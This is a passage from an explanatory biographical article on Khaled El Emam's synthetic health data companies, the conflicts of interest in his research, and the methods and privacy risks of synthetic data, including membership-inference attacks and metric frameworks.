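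By then Replica had 15 employees and was testing its software with Merck Canada and the University of Alberta. The Alberta work led to a joint paper by Mosquera, El Emam and colleagues (2023), *A method for generating synthetic longitudinal health data*. The Ottawa Business Journal reported in *Ottawa’s Replica Analytics using ‘synthetic data’ to ease medical researchers’ pain points* that revenue had grown tenfold in 2020, though a company that new must have started from very little. El Emam warned in the same article that it was early days and the platform was still being tested.

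He expected to raise more money within months, but in the autumn of 2021 he dropped that plan and pursued a deal with Aetion, a New York company that analyses real-world data for drug makers and regulators. He told the Ottawa Business Journal that this would let Replica grow faster than new investment would. Aetion had more money and better access to patient data. Investors could not easily have supplied that access, which Replica needed because its software learned from real records held by other organisations.

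The deal closed in late December 2021, and Aetion (2022) announced it on 4 January, again without giving a price. Replica stayed in Ottawa as a subsidiary, with El Emam as senior vice-president and general manager. He hoped to double the staff within the year.

It isn't clear when he left. *An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data* (El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues, 2024), published that March, still lists Replica among its authors' affiliations. A biography for the 2025 annual meeting of DIA, an association for people who develop medicines, mentions no post at Replica or Aetion. Datavant, a US company that moves health records between organisations, completed its purchase of Aetion on 11 July 2025 (Datavant, 2025). Its announcement describes Aetion's main analysis platform but not Replica's software, which may survive inside Datavant, perhaps under another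 name, or may have been discontinued.

### Woodway Assurance and the unnamed companies

El Emam's newest known company, Woodway Assurance (2025), has as its main product software that checks de-identified and synthetic data rather than producing them. The company launched the software, EviData, in October 2025. EviData examines a dataset and reports how easily someone could re-identify the people in it and how useful the data still are. Organisations want such a report before they train an AI model on personal data or pass the data to somebody else.

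Aventure Capital led Woodway's first funding round of $1 million in December 2025, and Nina Capital added $500,000 in July 2026. The Ottawa Business Journal reported that Woodway then had 13 employees and that its customers included the marketing consultancy Environics Analytics. Another customer, the health data platform ARCHIMEDES, is building EviData into its own service.

EviData also shows a change in El Emam's commercial message about synthetic data. Replica had told customers that its artificial records were as useful as real ones and free of their privacy concerns. A product that tests synthetic datasets for re-identification risk only makes sense if some of them carry that risk. Both positions can hold if most synthetic datasets are safe but nobody can tell which without measuring, which is a more careful claim than Replica's.

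Woodway has recently entered a dispute outside health care. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines. The European Commission says that its technical measures, backed by contracts and yearly audits, make the remaining risk of re-identification insignificant. Google appealed the requirement in September 2026, calling the anonymisation insufficient (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). In November, Woodway Assurance (2026) took a position closer to Google's than to the Commission's, announcing that the Commission needed to update its measures to ensure a low privacy risk.

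These four companies are only half of the eight El Emam now counts. Cutter's *Khaled Emam*, a biography from his time as chief executive of Privacy Analytics, credits him with five. Two of these are TrialStat and Privacy Analytics, and the other three, which he had founded or co-founded by 2016, remain unidentified. Replica would make six, the figure Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) was still using in March. The Electronic Health Information Laboratory now gives the total as eight. Woodway is presumably the seventh, and the eighth seems to be another recent company.

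The laboratory's biography mentions "product and services companies", so some of the missing four may have been small consultancies. Zonebourse's *Khaled El-Emam*, an entry in an investor database, lists him as a director of Canary Medical, a Vancouver maker of medical devices, but names William Hunter as its founder, so it is not one of the four.

### Researcher and seller

Since 2005 El Emam has combined his companies with posts as a professor and hospital scientist. He says in the University of Ottawa's *Next-Gen Innovation* that innovation and commercialisation "can—and should—happen together". His employers agree, and the CHEO Research Institute's *Innovation* (2022) presents Privacy Analytics and Replica as proof of the benefits of commercialisation, while acknowledging that academics differ about it. It mainly argues that companies bring research into use sooner. El Emam adds that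 funding agencies care about the social and economic effects of the work they pay for, and that Replica's ties to his laboratory helped it attract and train staff.

The argument about speed has some merit, because publishing a method doesn't get everyone to use it. Researchers had published ways of measuring re-identification risk for many years before Rodriguez and colleagues found high risk scores in supposedly anonymised trial datasets in 2025. But Privacy Analytics had been selling such a method since 2007, so selling it hasn't solved the problem either.

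The case that Ontario benefited is more mixed. FACIT (2020) said its investments were meant to keep the value of Ontario's technology in the province. It backed Privacy Analytics and Replica, and American companies bought both. The buyers kept the businesses in Ontario, at least at first. FACIT may have made a good return, but outsiders can't tell because the prices are undisclosed.

A more serious concern is that El Emam has repeatedly evaluated the kinds of method that his companies sold. Privacy Analytics advertised its methodology as peer-reviewed, so a favourable paper could help sales as well as science. The overlap goes back to his survey of electronic data capture in Canadian trials, which covered 2006 and 2007, when TrialStat was selling to that market. His 2011 review of re-identification attacks treated data de-identified to a standard separately from other data. The distinction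 is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company that de-identifies data this way.

He did not always declare the interest. The statement in that review disclosed all four authors' paid consulting on de-identification and omitted only his founding of Privacy Analytics, which the journal added in a 2015 correction. *De-identifying a public use microdata file*, also from 2011, is a clearer case. El Emam designed this study of Canadian hospital discharge records and developed its algorithm for suppressing risky details. The authors declared no competing interests, although he had been running a de-identification company for four years.

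Later papers are more open about his company ties. In *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* (2013), he declared his consulting and his financial interest in Privacy Analytics. A 2021 paper by Azizi, Zheng and colleagues, which tested whether synthetic trial data could replace real data, listed two of El Emam's co-authors as affiliated with Replica. In *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (2025), he declared that he owned shares in Aetion.

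None of this shows that a commercial interest changed a result, and the missing declarations may have been oversights, since he ran Privacy Analytics openly. But a declaration only warns readers about an interest, so tests by people with nothing to sell, such as Narayanan's analysis of the Heritage data, are more useful.

Woodway raises the question in a new form, because El Emam also helps shape the standards for the product's field. He helped design the 2025 study on privacy metrics and sat on its expert panel, three months before Woodway launched software that assesses the privacy of synthetic data. The panel had twelve other members, so he could not have written the rules alone. Woodway Assurance (2026) notes that EviData's reports also follow guidance from Ontario's privacy commissioner. El Emam spent a year as scholar-in-residence at the commissioner's office and sits on its strategic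 advisory council. Customers presumably pay partly for this expertise, but he is also advising a regulator whose guidance his company charges to apply.

Woodway calls EviData an independent third-party assessment, and it is independent in the sense that the data holder doesn't assess its own work. But version 3.0, which Woodway Assurance (2026) released in June, also helps organisations transform their data, so a customer could use the same company's software to alter a dataset and then judge whether the alteration was good enough. Financial auditors generally may not prepare the accounts they audit, to avoid a similar conflict of interest.

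## What has he done with synthetic data and as research chair in medical AI?

El Emam's second Canada Research Chair, in medical AI, focuses largely on synthetic data. The University of Ottawa's *Two new Tier 1 Canada Research Chairs at the Faculty of Medicine* gives its purpose as developing a way to synthesise complex health data, to make data easier to share and to speed up clinical studies by adding simulated patients. The announcement is undated, but he probably took up the chair in about 2022, because a biography on the website of Canada's Panel on Research Ethics lists the chair and describes Aetion's purchase of Replica Analytics, in December 2021, as recent.

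### How sequential synthesis works

El Emam's group has tried several kinds of generator, and sequential synthesis appears repeatedly in its papers. *Evaluating Identity Disclosure Risk in Fully Synthetic Health Data* (El Emam, Mosquera and Bass, 2020) describes that method step by step. Lucy Mosquera, his most frequent co-author on the subject in those years, was director of data science at Replica.

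The method models one variable at a time, each given the ones before it. With age, diagnosis and length of hospital stay, it splits the joint probability into three parts (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(age, diagnosis, stay) = P(age) × P(diagnosis | age) × P(stay | age, diagnosis)

The second and third parts are usually decision trees, which sort real patients into groups by asking yes-or-no questions about them. With invented numbers, the software creates a record like this:

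1. It draws an age from the real ages, say 74.
2. A tree that predicts diagnosis from age has put everyone over 65 in one group of 40 patients. Twenty have heart failure, 12 have diabetes and 8 have asthma. The software draws one of these diagnoses at random, so heart failure has a probability of one half.
3. Another tree predicts the stay from age and diagnosis. The 20 patients over 65 with heart failure stayed between 3 and 12 days, and the software draws one of their stays, say 8 days.

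The new record describes a 74-year-old with heart failure who stayed 8 days, and the real data may contain no such patient. But if only one patient over 65 had heart failure and the tree put her in a group of her own, every synthetic record drawn from that group would have her exact length of stay. Requiring larger groups prevents this but loses detail.

Trees have a practical advantage in medicine. *Synthetic Data for Sharing and Exploration in High-Performance Sport* justifies its choice of trees by noting that they tend to work well on small datasets, such as those from clinical trials, whereas deep learning needs very large ones. However, the order in which variables are synthesized can matter. *Releasing synthetic data from the Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children* found that synthesizing the exposure and the outcome last sometimes preserved their relationship better, contrary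 to earlier advice to start with the most important variables.

### Does an analysis give the same answer?

Synthetic data must pass tests of utility and privacy. Utility is how closely an analysis of the synthetic data matches the same analysis of the real data. Because the software samples at random, a single synthetic dataset can mislead by chance. El Emam and colleagues examined this problem in their 2024 replicability study, using logistic regressions on three real datasets. *Synthetic health data in Canada* summarises their finding that combining at least ten synthetic datasets gave markedly more consistent estimates than using one.

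The group's most ambitious use of the method is to add simulated patients to cancer trials that recruited too few. Between 20% and 50% of adult cancer trials fail to finish or to reach their recruitment goals, which exposes patients to side effects for little scientific benefit. In *Augmenting Insufficiently Accruing Oncology Clinical Trials Using Generative Models*, El Kababji, Mitsakakis and colleagues (2025) took nine completed breast cancer trials with 50 to 7,576 participants. They removed the last 10% to 50% of patients to join each trial, trained a generator on the rest and simulated replacements. They did this ten times for each trial, combined the results and compared them with the published analysis. They tested four generators and the bootstrap, which fills the gaps with random copies of the remaining patients.

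Sequential synthesis did best. With up to 40% of patients removed, its results matched the original conclusion (the same direction of effect and finding on statistical significance) in 88% to 100% of the analyses, and every new estimate fell within the original 95% confidence interval. Results from the bootstrap matched the original conclusion in 78% to 89% of the analyses.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because only one of the full trials had a statistically significant result. If a full trial shows no significant effect, a smaller version usually won't either. El Kababji and colleagues also analysed the shortened trials without simulated patients, which worked about as well as the bootstrap. It gave the original conclusion in eight of nine analyses (89%) with 20% of patients removed, and in seven of nine (78%) with 50% removed.

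The comparison with sequential synthesis is also slightly uneven. The group had set its software not to train on fewer than 50 patients, so it could not run on the smallest trial, and they left that trial out of the method's score. The 88% therefore reflects one failure in eight analyses.

The exception was REaCT-ILIAD, a trial that compared the drug olanzapine with a placebo in 218 patients. Sequential synthesis preserved its significant result with up to 40% of patients removed, and the bootstrap did so with up to 30% removed. The evidence that simulated patients can recover a real finding therefore comes mainly from one trial. Any generator trained on the first 131 patients has no data on the other 87, so it works only if later patients respond as earlier ones did. El Kababji and colleagues looked for a change over time in seven analyses and found no sign of one, but they warned that surgical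 trials might differ because surgeons improve with practice. They called for tests on trials still in progress and said that researchers should still try to recruit everyone they need.

### How much do synthetic records reveal?

The privacy test checks whether somebody can learn that a particular person was in the source data, which is called membership disclosure, and whether they can learn something new about that person.

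El Emam, Mosquera and Bass illustrated the second part with an invented population that included one North African, who earned $95,000. A synthetic dataset based on it contained a North African earning $100,000, so anyone who knew the man could find his match and learn roughly what he earned. The only European earned $70,000, but his synthetic match earned $110,000, which would mislead an attacker. The researchers therefore counted a match as harmful only if it revealed something unusual and roughly correct.

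They applied this measure to hospital records from Washington State, whose data Sweeney had attacked, and to Canadian COVID-19 cases. Synthesis cut the risk from 0.098 to 0.020 in the hospital data and from 0.034 to 0.0086 in the COVID-19 data, against a threshold of 0.09. All four figures are discounted for errors in the data and for matches an attacker could not confirm. They are also averages, so a few people could be at much higher risk.

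In *Validating a membership disclosure metric for synthetic health data*, El Emam, Mosquera and Fang (2022) corrected a common way of simulating a membership attack. The simulated attacker compares known people with the synthetic records and claims that anyone with a close match was in the source data. Earlier studies had drawn half of these known people from the source data. El Emam and colleagues showed that this gives the right answer only if the source data cover half the population. The share drawn from the source data should instead equal the number of people in the source data divided by the size of the population.

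They scored the attacker by F1, which combines the share of claims that are correct with the share of members found. An attacker who ignores the synthetic data and claims that everybody is a member already scores

F₀ = 2(n/N) / (1 + n/N)

so they measured only the improvement on this:

M = (F1 − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

If the source data cover a tenth of the population, F₀ is 0.18. An attacker who scores 0.30 then has an M of 0.14, below the limit of 0.2 that El Emam and colleagues adopted from earlier work. The formula has the same structure as Cohen's kappa, which he had used in the 1990s to correct for chance agreement between software assessors.

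### The case that synthetic data still leak

El Emam's 2020 paper explained that a synthetic record can still match a real person if the generator fits the real data too closely. The CHEO Research Institute gave a simpler account of the risk when it announced Replica's sale in March 2022. It said that synthetic data can be shared more freely because there is "no one-to-one mapping back to a person".

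The best-known evidence of such leaks is *Synthetic Data* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2020), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2022. In the paper, an attacker sees only a synthetic dataset and guesses whether a target person was in the source data. To prepare, the attacker trains the same kind of generator many times on other records, sometimes with the target included and sometimes without, then trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart.

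They measured the privacy gain, which is 1 if the synthetic data don't help the attacker at all and 0 if they reveal as much as the original data. They ran the attack on Texas hospital records and on a standard census dataset, with 1,000 records at a time. For people chosen at random, the gain was close to 1. They also chose five unusual hospital patients, such as those with very high bills or severe illness. In one version of the attack, the average gain for four of the five was below 0.8 with all three ordinary generators, and a deep learning generator called CTGAN gave one patient almost no protection.

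Stadler and colleagues then tried two generators designed for differential privacy. The published software leaked because it read details such as the range of each variable straight from the real data. Repairing it protected most of the unusual patients but made the data less useful. They concluded that synthetic data offer no better a trade-off overall between privacy and usefulness than older anonymisation. But older anonymisation left three of the five hospital patients highly exposed, and one of the ordinary synthetic data generators protected those three better.

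In 2022, El Emam and colleagues objected that attacks of this kind assume too much, because the attacker needs a large set of real records from the same population and has to know the details of the generator. The first point is fair, since Stadler and colleagues gave their attacker 10,000 real records to attack a dataset of 1,000. The second is weaker, because although El Emam and colleagues said that a data holder would not normally share a generator's trained weights, this attacker never sees them and only needs to know the training method.

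The group gave a fuller answer in 2025 with *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data*. Its first author was Lisa Pilgram, an EHIL researcher also affiliated with the Charité hospital in Berlin, and its second was Fida Dankar of the CHEO Research Institute. The expert panel rated statements over three rounds and agreed on ten recommendations. The paper calls it naive to conclude that synthetic data are safe because no record maps to a real person. It also rejects the most common test, which only measures how similar the synthetic records are to the real ones.

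Some of the recommendations correct El Emam's earlier work. In 2022 he illustrated membership disclosure with a study of HIV patients, where learning that someone took part reveals that they have HIV. But his metric assumes that the attacker's targets come from the same population as the study, in which case they all have HIV and the attacker already knows it. The framework describes this inconsistency in the wider literature and recommends that analysts match the metric to the threat. The panel was also unsure about the limit of 0.2, so did not recommend it.

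Two recommendations are directly relevant to the work of Stadler and colleagues. One is not to test only people whom the analyst has picked out as vulnerable, because others may be more exposed. This is sensible as long as the data holder checks the worst results as well as the average, since unusual patients in the 2020 study were at risk where the average looked safe. The other is to test differentially private data like any other unless the privacy budget, which limits how much one person can affect the results, is close to zero. Even that exception seems too broad, because Stadler and colleagues used a budget of 0.1, the lowest value mentioned in the framework, and the faulty software still left two of the five hospital patients almost unprotected.

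Newer research has found further privacy risks in synthetic data. *Finding Connections* (2026) shows that generators for linked tables, such as patients and their hospital visits, reveal who was in the source data, and that testing each table separately understates the risk. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) describes attacks on a type of synthetic data that organisations have already used to publish real people's health data. The researchers withheld the code for one attack because nobody can be sure of deleting every copy of the published data. Neither paper shows that sequential synthesis, El Emam's preferred method, is unsafe. But in *Benchmarking privacy and utility in synthetic tabular cohorts for Alzheimer's disease research*, only two methods produced sufficiently useful data, and both had lower privacy ratings. One of them was Synthpop, a widely used program for sequential synthesis.

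His group now holds that synthetic data can be safe but that the data holder has to measure the risk each time. The main objection is the one Narayanan and Felten raised against his de-identification work. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* points out that passing a simulated attack proves nothing about other attacks, and that the protection weakens as attacks improve. Differential privacy offers a proof, but the software has to implement it correctly and the data lose some of their value. Measurement is a reasonable compromise when the recipients are known and the data holder can withdraw access, but it is a weaker basis for publishing records, which can't be taken back.

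### Test data for other researchers

In 2026 the group turned to another use of synthetic data, comparing machine-learning methods. Researchers often choose their own datasets for these comparisons, and may choose ones on which their method does well. In *Generating Benchmark Health Data Using a Tabular Diffusion Transformer*, Yan, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) built a model that learns from many health datasets at once and generates new ones for such comparisons. Dankar and El Emam were the senior authors, and the other authors included Dan Liu of EHIL and Linglong Kong of the University of Alberta.

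Health datasets have different columns, so the model can't learn from them directly. Yan and colleagues summarised every column by the shape of its distribution, number of categories, share of missing values and correlations with the other columns. They then trained a diffusion model on these summaries, teaching it to turn random noise into realistic new ones. The software draws records from the new summaries. These records resemble health data in general and are not meant to reproduce any one dataset.

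Yan and colleagues reported that the generated summaries were close to real ones but still varied. However, the summaries cover only relationships between pairs of columns. A pattern that depends on three columns, such as a drug that harms only older women, would largely be lost, so simple methods may do better on the benchmarks than on real data. The laboratory has also published a study of "hallucinations" in synthetic health data and their effect on models that predict patients' outcomes.

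### Public roles and the 2026 award

El Emam was appointed scholar-in-residence with Ontario's privacy commissioner in May 2024. He belongs to the European Medicines Agency's Technical Anonymization Group and to the Panel on Research Ethics, which advises on Canada's national policy for research involving people. He is co-editor-in-chief of the journal *JMIR AI*. In February 2026 the University of Ottawa launched the Ottawa Medical AI Research Institute under his direction. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *University of Ottawa launches AI medical hub* (2026) describes the institute as a resource hub for research and teaching in medical AI.

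On 20 July 2026 his laboratory received the Privacy and Human Rights Award from the Global Privacy Assembly and Access Now, a digital rights group. The Assembly gives the award only to organisations and lists EHIL as the winner, although the university names El Emam, who accepted it on the laboratory's behalf. According to Dufresne's *Remarks by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2026), the selection committee considered 31 nominations. Dufresne, who presented the award, praised EHIL for tools that let researchers use health data while protecting patients. Patricia Kosseim, Ontario's privacy commissioner, had nominated the laboratory. Her office had hosted El Emam as a scholar and still has him on its advisory council, so she knew the work well but was not a detached observer.

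### Technology and the law

In *Trust, innovation, impact*, a University of Ottawa article about the award, El Emam said, "I think technology is going to solve the problem." He argued that protective technology can develop as fast as the AI systems that use the data, while laws and policies take a long time to catch up. He still considers laws important, according to the article.

The consensus framework that he helped to write contains much of the strongest case for relying on law as well. A privacy metric produces a number, and somebody has to decide what number is acceptable. According to the framework, that decision depends on how sensitive the data are, what harm could follow and whether people received proper notice or gave consent. These are not technical questions, and a company that profits from releasing the data is badly placed to answer them alone.

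Privacy metrics also cover only the people in the dataset. If a synthetic dataset accurately shows a high rate of addiction in one neighbourhood, an insurer could raise everyone's premiums there. People who were never in the data would be worse off, even though no record had leaked. According to the framework, its metrics are not enough to address such harms to groups, which need a broader ethical framework.

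Finally, protective technology works only if data holders use it, and the framework cites a review which found that developers of synthetic health data sometimes don't assess privacy at all. *Rethinking Trust in Synthetic Health Data*, which draws on seven European research projects, likewise argues that better technology is not enough without clear regulation and careful management of the source data. El Emam is probably right that legislators can't keep up with each new generator or attack, but a law can require hospitals to test their data by the best current method, make them liable if they don't, and leave the choice of method to specialists.
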